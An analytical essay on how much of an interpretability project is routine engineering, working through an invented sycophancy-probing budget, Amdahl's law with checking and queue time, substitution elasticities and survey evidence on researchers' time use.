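# How much interpretability research is routine engineering, and what automating it changes

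## What an interpretability project consists of

Interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers design the training process, but the model learns its own way of doing the task, and the developers usually do not know how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for understanding a network's decisions, which is whether people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

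Researchers spend much of the working day writing analysis code, running dozens or hundreds of versions of one experiment, drawing plots and hunting for bugs. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps towards a goal a person sets, now do a lot of this work well. How much this speeds up research depends on what share of the work these tasks were, and on whether the people who choose hypotheses and judge results can keep up. Estimating either requires a fairly exact picture of what goes into a project.

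### The basic tools

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the activations at layer 20 are the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier layers (see the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). These numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A property of the text may correspond to a direction in that space, so that the text has more of the property the further the point lies along that direction. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that language models represent many features this way.

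Researchers usually find such a direction with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. Probes take little compute to train, but they easily give misleading results. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes need carefully chosen data and that they detect correlations, which may not be causal. For example, a probe that separates flattering answers from honest ones may be detecting length if the flattering answers in its training data are longer.

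To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they remove or replace part of the computation to see what depends on it. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching, which is closely related to ablation, copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls patching the gold standard for causal attribution and lists its weaknesses as the computation it requires and the explosion in the number of combinations to try.

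A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. This helps because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a particular behaviour. Explaining a mechanism from a list of SAE features takes further analysis, which Sharkey and colleagues say can be labour-intensive.

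### An invented project

Suppose two researchers want to know whether an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has an internal direction that tracks sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. The project is invented, but nearly every step has a counterpart in published work. The closest match is *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a small study by Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) that steered two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, away from sycophancy.

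The researchers first have to decide what question to ask. In a study of sycophancy, for example, a model that agrees with a user's philosophical views fails differently from one that agrees that water is an element, and the same direction in the model's activations may not represent both failures. The researchers also spend a few days reading to find out what others have already shown.

Next they build pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour and as little else as possible. Methods vary a good deal. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 sentence pairs for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions with opposing standing instructions to the model, worded five ways in each direction. Kelkar and colleagues drew on about 2,000 two-option questions, each with one answer labelled sycophantic and the other honest.

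Then comes code. It runs every prompt through the model, stores the activations at each layer, and computes a candidate direction. The simplest recipe takes the average difference between the two sides of the pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the sycophantic and the honest member of pair i. The researchers also train probes, and here the number of runs grows quickly. Their model has 32 layers. They try five settings of the probe's regularisation, which controls how strongly training discourages large weights, and repeat each combination with three random seeds, the numbers that fix how the data divide into training and test sets. That makes 32 × 5 × 3 = 480 runs. Running one experiment many times with different settings is called a sweep. Each probe trains in seconds, so the cost in human time lies in launching the runs, restarting the ones that crash,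 and gathering 480 results into one table.

Not every project sweeps over layers. *Persona Matters* computed vectors at all layers but steered at only one, about halfway up, because earlier work had found the middle layers most effective. Kelkar and colleagues took their layers from an existing library and instead tried nine steering strengths for each model. They chose the strength on one half of the questions and tested it on the other, since choosing on the test data would have inflated the result. Our two researchers have the same problem, because the best of their 480 probes looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.

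The plots show probe accuracy by layer, and the first ones look wrong. An off-by-one error has stored the activations of the wrong token, say, or the same question sits in both training and test sets. After the repairs comes the causal test. To steer, the code replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. To ablate the direction, it subtracts the part of h that lies along v, which for a vector of length one is h′ = h − (h·v)v. If agreement falls under ablation and rises with α, the direction probably does some work in the model. "Probably" because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, so the researchers need controls. They must then decide what the whole pattern means and write it up.

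Here is a budget for the project. The hours are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Work | Hours | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data, including the prompt pairs | 10 | routine |
| Writing code for activations, probes, ablation and steering | 15 | routine |
| Running the sweep | 10 | routine |
| Making plots | 10 | routine |
| Debugging | 15 | routine |
| Choosing the question and reading | 12 | other |
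| Designing controls | 8 | other |
| Interpreting results | 12 | other |
| Writing up | 8 | other |
| **Total** | **100** | **60 routine, 40 other** |

These are hours of labour, not the elapsed time from the start of the project to its result. Two people could put in 100 hours within a fortnight or over four months, depending on queues for computing time, their other duties and how long they leave a puzzling result unresolved.

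The table also makes the work look more orderly than it is. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides research into four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). In ideation, the researcher picks a problem. In exploration, they gather information, often before they know the right question to ask. Understanding begins once they have hypotheses specific enough to write down, and they then look for evidence for and against them. In distillation, they compress the findings into claims that would persuade a sceptical outsider. Researchers move back and forth between the stages, and Nanda says they often discover a missing experiment while writing up.

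Researchers write code, make plots and debug in most of these stages, but for different purposes that a timesheet would not show. In the exploration stage, a researcher draws twenty quick plots to see whether anything odd appears. Nanda counts the ability to tell an interesting anomaly from a boring one as part of research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In the understanding stage, the researcher draws one plot because it separates two hypotheses.

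### Epoch AI's task list

The budget divides the work into nine lines. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a far more detailed breakdown. It is a first attempt to list everything that AI research involves, and is modelled on O\*NET, the US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate what work might be automated. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its closest occupation to AI researcher has fifteen tasks, and the first, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers almost anything an AI researcher does.

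Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to the company's own use of agents, gives a short description of each:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where resources go
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
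- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

The invented project fits these categories fairly easily. Choosing the question and reading go under Decide (12 hours), controls under Design (8), data and code under Build (25), the sweep under Run (10), plots and interpretation under Analyse (22), and the write-up under Communicate (8). Debugging (15) belongs partly to Build and partly to Run. Analyse mixes ten hours of routine plotting with twelve hours of working out what the plots mean. Counting only Build, Run and debugging as routine work would therefore miss the plotting and give 50 hours instead of 60.

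Each task on the list also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is occasionally convenient, at 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a human still leads, and at 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The compilers built the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and they call their scoring "quite subjective". The ratings are useful as informed opinion about what agents could do in mid-2026, but they do not measure how many hours a task takes.

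Epoch AI's list describes work at frontier AI companies, so one of the three divisions of Run covers keeping large computing clusters healthy and another covers keeping a public service stable. Two people studying a downloaded model do neither. A good part of the effort in their interpretability project may fall within a handful of the sixty-odd tasks, so an average over the whole list would be a poor guide to their work.

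### What counts as routine

Routine research engineering is work whose goal has already been set. It consists of writing analysis code, preparing data, running experiments, making plots and debugging. The routine share, p, is the fraction of a project's human working hours that goes to this work before agents come into use. It is the main input to any estimate of how much time automation could save. In the invented project, p is 60%.

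The definition concerns the goal of the individual job, so a job can be routine even when the project has no hypothesis yet. "Plot probe accuracy against layer for all three seeds" is a settled request, and a competent programmer who knew nothing about sycophancy could tell when it was done. Deciding to plot accuracy against layer is not routine. Whether a job is routine is also separate from whether AI can do it. Nanda recommends AI research tools for literature reviews, and he names Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked from his old blog posts and a long voice memo, as co-author of his post. Reading and writing are still not routine, because the researcher is deciding what to look for and what to claim while doing them.

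Debugging time is the hardest to classify as routine engineering or interpretation, because a bug sometimes turns out to be a finding. Kelkar and colleagues used ready-made vectors for roles such as Sceptic and Judge, and two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, gave strange results. Steering towards them made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. This looks like a sign error in the code, but the study reports it as a result, one that limits the claim that pushing a model towards a critical persona makes it less sycophantic. A sensible way to count the hours is to treat the hunt for a coding error as routine until somebody suspects that the oddity is real, and as interpretation afterwards, though few people would keep such detailed records.

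The reverse also happens, when a finding rests partly on a flaw in the set-up. In the same study, 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions for each seed also appeared in another seed's tuning data. Counting the overlap is mechanical, and an agent could do it in a minute, but someone still has to think of asking for the count and then judge whether an overlap of that size could change the conclusion. The study does not quantify the overlap's effect.

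Plots raise a similar difficulty, because their design determines what a reader can see. Gemma has a 93% bias towards whichever answer is labelled A, which Kelkar and colleagues countered by showing it all 300 questions with the answers in both orders. A chart that averages the two orders hides this bias, which is appropriate when the subject is sycophancy. A researcher who didn't yet know about the bias would need a chart that shows the two orders separately. Choosing the right chart matters more than drawing it, which takes about an hour in either case.

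The budget counts controls as non-routine work because the hard part is thinking of the right one. Kelkar and colleagues compared their role vectors with a vector built specifically from sycophancy data. On Qwen, the three main critical roles together achieved 98% of that vector's effect, though they weren't built for the purpose. The study also tried ten random vectors at the same strength. On Gemma, these barely changed the sycophancy measure, and the critical roles lay 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random vectors also lowered sycophancy, by widely varying amounts, and the critical roles lay only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Generating ten random vectors takes a few lines of code, so the valuable part is knowing that the 98% figure needs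 them for comparison. But random-vector controls are now familiar enough that an agent might add one unprompted, and a control becomes more routine as it becomes standard practice.

With cases like these, p is better read as a range. Suppose a strict counter decides that 5 of the 15 debugging hours, 3 of the plotting hours and 3 of the data hours (for matching the prompt pairs, which involves judgement about confounds) are not routine. The routine share falls to 49%. A generous counter who still counts those hours as routine, and adds 4 hours of formatting and reference-checking from the write-up, gets 64% for the same work.

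### Hours, tasks and tokens

Published figures on automation often measure a share of something other than hours, and the choice of unit makes a large difference. Five of the nine tasks in the budget are routine, or 56%. If someone splits debugging into three tasks (data bugs, code bugs, crashed runs), the figure becomes seven of eleven, or 64%, though the hours are the same. Any share of tasks therefore depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly become automated at very different times, and divided tasks involving taste more finely because people disagree most about them. That is a sensible way to track automation, but it probably gives judgement a larger share of the list than of working hours.

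Task lists also omit some of the work people do. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that researchers at Stanford interviewed 132 workers to draw up task lists for six occupations, and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. The fuller lists can change estimates of how exposed an occupation is to AI. This isn't direct evidence about interpretability, but the field is so young that researchers have had little time to write down its tasks.

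Token shares are an even worse measure of hours. A company can sort the tokens its agents produce by the kind of work they served. OpenAI did so with Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. That fraction reflects what researchers delegate rather than how long they spend planning, because an hour of argument at a whiteboard generates no tokens, while an agent that rewrites a plotting script nine times generates plenty and may take only two minutes of its user's time. In the invented project, 95% of agent tokens could easily go to the five routine lines with p still at 60%.

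Sorting chats into work activities also introduces error. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for and compared their measures with ones that other researchers derive from chat logs. They found that the two differ in concept, and that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. A request to fix a Python script might come from an interpretability researcher or from someone repairing a billing system, and its text won't always show which.

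The measured share of routine work also depends on when it is measured, even if the unit is hours. As agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, the rest fills more of the researcher's day. OpenAI mentions this when it warns that its activity figures can be hard to interpret. If agents cut the 60 routine hours to 20, the project takes 60 hours in all, and people surveyed on it would report spending a third of their time on routine work. The routine share as defined here would still be 60%, because it is based on how people would have done the project without agents.

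## How much faster a project gets when part of it is automated

Agents can save at most the share of a project's labour that is routine. Amdahl's law, based on an argument Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, is a formula for the equivalent limit in computer programs, where speeding up one part of the code leaves the rest as slow as before. It applies to a research project with little change.

### Amdahl's law

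Suppose a project takes T hours without agents, and a fraction p of those hours is routine. Agents make the routine part s times faster, measured in human time. With s = 10, a job that used to take someone ten hours takes one hour of instructing and correcting an agent. The routine part now takes pT/s hours and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

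In the invented sycophancy project, 60 of the 100 hours are routine, so p is 0.6. At s = 10, the routine work takes 6 hours and the other work still takes 40, so the project takes 46 hours and is 2.17 times as fast. Even if agents did the routine work with no human time, the other 40 hours would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 for any value of s.

| Routine share p | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 20 | Ceiling |
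|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 5 |

Once s reaches about 10, the overall speed-up depends far more on p than on s. In the example, doubling s to 20 saves three more hours, while having 70 routine hours instead of 60 would save nine more. With s = 10, the strict and generous counts of this one project, 49% and 64%, give speed-ups of 1.79 and 2.36. Ten is a round number used for the arithmetic, and measuring the real value of s would take timed trials.

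The same formula has also been applied to science as a whole. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, points out that Amdahl's law gives roughly that result if 90% of scientific labour is routine, because the maximum speedup is then tenfold. Liang assumes the 90% figure without measuring it. If 80% is routine, the maximum speedup is fivefold, and a century of progress takes at least twenty years.

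### Checking time

So far the formula treats an agent's output as finished work. Somebody also has to find out whether the code and the conclusions are right. If v is this checking time as a fraction of the original hours, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + v)

Ten hours of checking (v = 0.1) bring the example to 56 hours, which lowers the speed-up from 2.17 to 1.79 and the ceiling from 2.5 to 2. Only extra checking counts, because the researchers would have checked their own code anyway, and the 15 hours of debugging already include some of that checking.

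Agents stop saving labour when the denominator reaches 1, which happens at

v = p(1 − 1/s)

For p = 0.6 and s = 10, the break-even point is 0.54, or 54 hours of checking in a 100-hour project. Each hour of checking reduces the time saved by an hour, so to keep a speed-up of even 1.5, the researchers can spend no more than about 21 hours on checking. With s = 2, the break-even point drops to 30 hours.

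A similar limit applies to single tasks. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that the speed-up can never exceed the unaided time divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that industry experts would otherwise do. OpenAI announced that models could complete these tasks about 100 times faster than the experts. If an expert reviews every output, however, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. If the expert also redoes the failed tasks, the speed-up is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A better model would fail less often, but the speed-up could not exceed 3.6 times unless reviewing got faster.

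Better agents should need less checking, though the saving may come slowly. In Lijo's model, a draft has a probability q of containing a serious defect, and the time a checker needs to find one follows an exponential distribution with mean κ. A checker who wants to minimise total expected time, including the cost of defects that slip through, should spend

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here c is the time later lost to a missed defect, and R is the time it takes to repair one that the checker finds. Below the error rate q†, checking isn't worth the time. With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, q† is about 0.85%. If an agent errs in half its drafts, the checker should spend about 20 minutes on each draft. If it errs in 5%, the checker should spend about 9. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore cuts checking time by a little over half. The share of drafts with an undetected error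 stays at about 0.85%, because the checker uses the whole improvement to save time.

This assumes that the checker knows the agent's error rate and that a steady search will find the defects. The second assumption holds better for a wrong figure in a table than for a confound in a probe. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that evaluating a result can mean going back to original sources, reproducing the analysis or running another experiment, and that this takes time even when the result is sound. More capable models can help with the checking, but they also produce more material to check. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* describes a reversal in programming, where writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and gives the example of OpenClaw, a software project with more than 2,500 pull requests (proposed changes to its code).

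The human effort that goes into checking and correcting an agent's work can still fall a great deal. Liang simulated projects in which an agent can't predict 30% of the decisions, and measured human effort in units of the effort needed to specify one such decision. Making the agent more accurate and able to catch most of its own errors cut the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36. Of that 0.36, 0.30 went into telling the agent what people wanted, which no improvement in accuracy would remove. These numbers depend on the effort Liang assumed for each task.

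### Labour hours and elapsed time

Both formulas count only labour, but when a result arrives also depends on waiting. Suppose the two researchers together put ten hours a day into the project, so that its 100 hours of labour take ten working days. They also send five batches of runs to a computing cluster shared with the rest of their institute: the sweep, a repeat of the sweep after they find the bug, the ablations, the steering runs and the controls. Each batch takes three working days to come back, mostly because of the queue, and they can't continue the project until it does. The project therefore takes 25 working days, ten of labour and 15 of waiting.

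Using agents reduces the labour to 5.6 days, including ten hours of checking. The fifteen days of waiting remain, so the project takes 20.6 days. It finishes only 1.21 times as fast, even though the researchers are 1.79 times as productive.

Agents may shorten the waiting too. If one tests the code on ten prompts before anyone submits it and catches the off-by-one error, the second sweep is unnecessary and the total drops to 17.6 days. But the rest of the institute also has agents, and if they submit more jobs and each of the five batches takes four days instead of three, the project lasts 25.6 days, slightly longer than before anyone had an agent. Researchers who probe a small model on their own machine wait minutes rather than days, so their elapsed time depends more on labour. At the other extreme, in AI research that trains new models, it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic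 change really improved a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

In biology, the speed-up from automation can depend heavily on how much time a project spends waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes a protein-engineering project that combined AI with automated testing. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. Its developers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. The same technology could therefore make such a project anywhere from 1 to about 50 times as fast.

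Researchers can work on other projects while they wait. In a year of 240 working days, our two researchers have 2,400 hours, enough for 24 projects at 100 hours each or, with automation, about 43 at 56 hours each. That is a 79% increase in finished projects, but to fill their time the two must keep nearly four going at once, up from two or three. Each project still takes around 21 days at best, four fewer than before, and probably longer, because results sit unread until somebody comes back to them.

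Adding people doesn't easily solve the problem. Liang also modelled teams in which each person's output has to fit with everybody else's. When agents cut the labour per unit of work tenfold, the best team size for a large task fell from 100 people to 18, but the shortest possible elapsed time fell only from 100 units to 55, because each person produced more for colleagues to integrate. The amount of coordination required is again an assumption.

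### The routine share after automation

In the example, 6 of the 46 remaining hours are routine, so the routine share of human time has fallen from 60% to 13%. In general it becomes

p′ = (p/s) / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Putting the 13% from a survey into Amdahl's law with s = 10 gives a speed-up of 1.13. This is the speed-up that a further tenfold improvement in coding agents would add now, so it doesn't show that the agents hardly matter to interpretability.

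An analyst who knows s can work back to the original share, since p = s·p′ / (1 + (s − 1)·p′). At s = 10, a reported share of 13% implies an original share of 60%. At s = 3, it implies only 31%. Surveys rarely measure s, so an estimate of the routine share needs a date and a description of the tools people were using. The same goes for companies' internal figures. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions a catalogue in which Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Those weights will shift as agents take over more of the tasks.

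### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, to the same standard and in the same proportions. Any of these could change once one kind of work becomes ten times faster.

Standards can slip without anyone noticing. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, leaving the two errors for somebody else to deal with. To compare such cases, he divides the time saved by the increase in the chance of an error, which gives the time lost per error at which the saving disappears. If our researchers skipped their ten hours of checking, and this raised the chance of a false conclusion by ten percentage points, they would save time overall only if a false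 conclusion took less than 100 hours to put right. It could easily take longer in a field where other groups build on published results.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off what AI can do, because the remaining tasks expand and new ones appear. With 54 hours free, the researchers may well look for their direction in four more models instead of finishing early. For this situation, Liang cites Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law that holds the time fixed and lets the amount of work grow. If the researchers still spend 60 hours on routine work, they get through what used to take 600. Adding the other 40 hours gives 6.4 times the original quantity of work, but it is worth 6.4 times as much only if the extra runs were needed.

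Running more experiments can sometimes replace thinking about which ones to run. *Persona Matters* relied on earlier studies to choose its steering layer, but a researcher whose agent can try all 32 layers overnight doesn't need to know those studies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the reverse, where careful design and selection substitute for running more experiments. But a bigger sweep makes it easier to pick a setting that did well by luck, and no sweep over layers will reveal a confound in the prompts.

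Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. They are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If researchers divide their hours between routine work and judgement in the best way, the same hours yield more research by a factor of

G = ((1 − p) + p·s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

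At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and at exactly 1 it becomes s^p. For p = 0.6 and s = 10 it gives:

| σ | Gain at s = 10 | Ceiling | Share of hours on routine work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 0.61 | 3.09 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 3.98 | none | 60% |
| 2 | 6.4 | none | 94% |

The last column shows that researchers spend more of their time on routine work after automation if experiments are good substitutes for judgement, because routine work has become the quickest way to learn anything. The predicted fall to 13% applies only if experiments and judgement are complements.

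Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the central value in a model of AI research as a whole, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That value comes from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and similar figures elsewhere draw on how capital replaces labour in whole economies, so none of them comes from observing interpretability researchers. The ceiling is very sensitive to this value, and at 0.83 it exceeds 200, which is so high that it barely limits the speedup.

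Attempts to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other in AI companies' research have been mostly inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu estimated this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means the two are strong substitutes. The elasticity was approximately zero, meaning almost no substitution, when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Both estimates are tentative, because they rest on 27 observations and the assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Interpretability work on a fixed open model probably resembles the first case, since the experiments don't need more computing power every year, while work on each new frontier model probably resembles the second.

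### Weak links and O-rings

When tasks are complements, the scarcest kind of work limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that when σ is below 1, even unlimited output of every task except one leaves total output equal to the output of that one task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

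These models cover the quantity of work but not its quality, and bad routine work can spoil good judgement. If the code has stored the wrong token's activations, even the most careful interpretation of the plots is worthless. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production by multiplying together the quality of every task. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a conclusion is sound only if ten steps are all correct, and each step has a 95% chance of being correct. The conclusion then has a 60% chance of being sound. If agents raise six routine steps to 99%, that chance rises to 77%. If they raise five of the six to 99% but do the last correctly only half the time, it falls from 60% to 39%.

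Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this model. A person divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets. A machine then takes over k tasks at a fixed quality θ, and the person spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through the comparison. Total output rises if

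θ > q₀ · ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

where q₀ is the quality of each task beforehand. With ten tasks, six of them handed over, the threshold is 54% of q₀. Agents that do the routine work only a little more than half as well as the researcher would still improve the whole, because the researcher now has two and a half times as long for everything else.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that quality grows in proportion to time. Under that assumption, output would rise 39-fold if the agents matched the researcher's old quality, but looking at a plot two and a half times as long doesn't make anyone's interpretation two and a half times as good. A smaller gain in quality is believable. Researchers could spend some of the freed hours on better controls and finish a more reliable study on the old schedule, which would count as no speed-up under Amdahl's law.

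All of this assumes that people can separate the routine tasks from the rest. The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) gives each task to whichever of human and AI does it better, multiplies the quality scores, and then considers jobs that people can't divide so finely. Suppose an agent scores 0.99 at making exploratory plots and 0.6 at spotting anomalies in them, while a researcher scores 0.95 and 0.9. The whole job scores 0.89 if the agent makes the plots and the researcher looks for anomalies, 0.86 if the researcher does both, and 0.59 if the agent does both. The gain from splitting the job is small, and it disappears if researchers notice anomalies partly because they draw the plots themselves.

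The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can do the neighbouring steps in the same block of work, so two jobs with equal shares of suitable tasks can gain different amounts. Suppose researchers spend half an hour checking the work each time an agent hands it back. If a project's 60 routine hours fall into two long stretches, checking takes one hour and the speed-up at s = 10 is 2.13. If the project is exploratory and alternates between a quick plot and a new idea twenty times, checking takes ten hours and the speed-up is 1.79.

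## Surveys, interviews and author records: estimating the routine share

Nobody seems to have published a record of how interpretability researchers divide their hours by kind of work, whether from diaries, labelled screen recordings or logged research sprints. Such records are feasible. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers watched recordings of 74 programming tasks and labelled what people were doing. Until somebody does the same for interpretability, any estimate of the routine share p has to rest on indirect evidence.

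### How researchers describe their time

Trainee programmes would be a good place to collect the missing data. In a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks each candidate to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem. About 32 go on to a five-week phase that ends with a two-week sprint in pairs, and about eight then spend 12 weeks writing papers. These are real projects of roughly known length, but Nanda does not break down the hours.

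Nanda says he supervises each pair for an hour and a half a week. Over 12 weeks that comes to 18 hours, about 2% of the 960 hours that two people working 40-hour weeks put in. He mainly contributes research taste, helping the trainees choose a problem, abandon a dead end or design a cleaner experiment. He writes that these skills take a long time to learn but "very little time to use", and that day-to-day coding and execution are crucial. The other 98% of the trainees' time is not all routine, because they also read, interpret results, write and make dozens of smaller decisions between meetings.

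Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students (METR, 2026). It asked how they divided their working time by activity but has not published the answers. The answers may not be very reliable, because the most common fault METR found was an impossible allocation of time, such as minimum figures that added up to 150% of the working week. Half the respondents also regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so their answers would describe the routine share after automation.

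METR published estimates of how much AI helps, which allow a rough check on the routine share, p. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), so a speed-up of G implies a routine share of at least 1 − 1/G. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which implies a share of at least 67%. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians for different wordings ran from 1.4 to 2 times, which implies minimum shares of 29% to 50%. METR trusts the value figures more, because people with AI take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Neither estimate is a firm lower bound for interpretability, because AI also saves time on reading and writing, and because people in an earlier METR study overestimated the effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

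More useful descriptions predate coding agents. In *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, ten researchers described their days, with at least one description dating from early 2022. On days of empirical work, Alex Turner, who has published on steering, spent about six hours coding, one reading and one or two in conversation, so coding took up 67% to 75% of the day. On theory days he divided his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking. Ethan Perez described whole projects, in which he spent about a month choosing what to do, one to six months on implementation, and about a month on final experiments and writing.

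The two accounts are consistent, though neither man was describing an interpretability project in particular. If coding takes 70% of the time during implementation, half that in the last month and none in the first, it takes 53% of a project with four months of implementation, 35% with one month and 57% with six. Coding's share of Turner's empirical days overstates its share of a whole project, because a project also includes weeks with little coding.

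Researchers' jobs also vary a great deal. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half his time in meetings, project discussions and reading groups. He split the other half between reading, writing, and technical work such as coding, debugging and making figures. If those three took equal time, the technical work took about 17% of his week. Dan Hendrycks did little coding because he managed other people who did it. The interviewers warn that their ten researchers are not a random sample.

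*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports the hours a researcher spent on a project outside interpretability, a study of AI-generated exam questions. The study took about 80 hours over ten days, including 42 hours building and running the data pipeline, ten acquiring and formatting data, and eight framing the research. Pipeline and data work made up 65% of the researcher's time, even with agents writing much of the code. If the agents doubled the speed of that work, it would have made up 79% of the time without them. But these figures are approximate and cover one project, and the researcher might not have attempted such an elaborate pipeline without agents.

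### Epoch AI's 2024 interviews

The most detailed account of how AI researchers divide their work is *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which Epoch AI published in August 2024, when AI tools mostly assisted programmers and rarely worked alone. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left them, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Four had experience developing large models. The others came from interpretability, research on algorithms and architectures, and work on improving models after their main training, so interpretability makes up only a small part of the evidence.

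The participants described a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, along with communication and studying other people's work. Owen put writing prototypes, making code faster and debugging under "designing experiments". In the sycophancy budget these tasks are routine, while designing controls is not, so his headings do not translate directly into a routine share. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Those who trained large models found running experiments a burden, and one kept a big spreadsheet to schedule planned runs.

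All eight interviewees said that engineering and debugging could take a great deal of time, though the more senior ones did less of it themselves. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were very important. Their descriptions suggest that this work took little dedicated time, but Owen cautions that it is hard to measure because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments.

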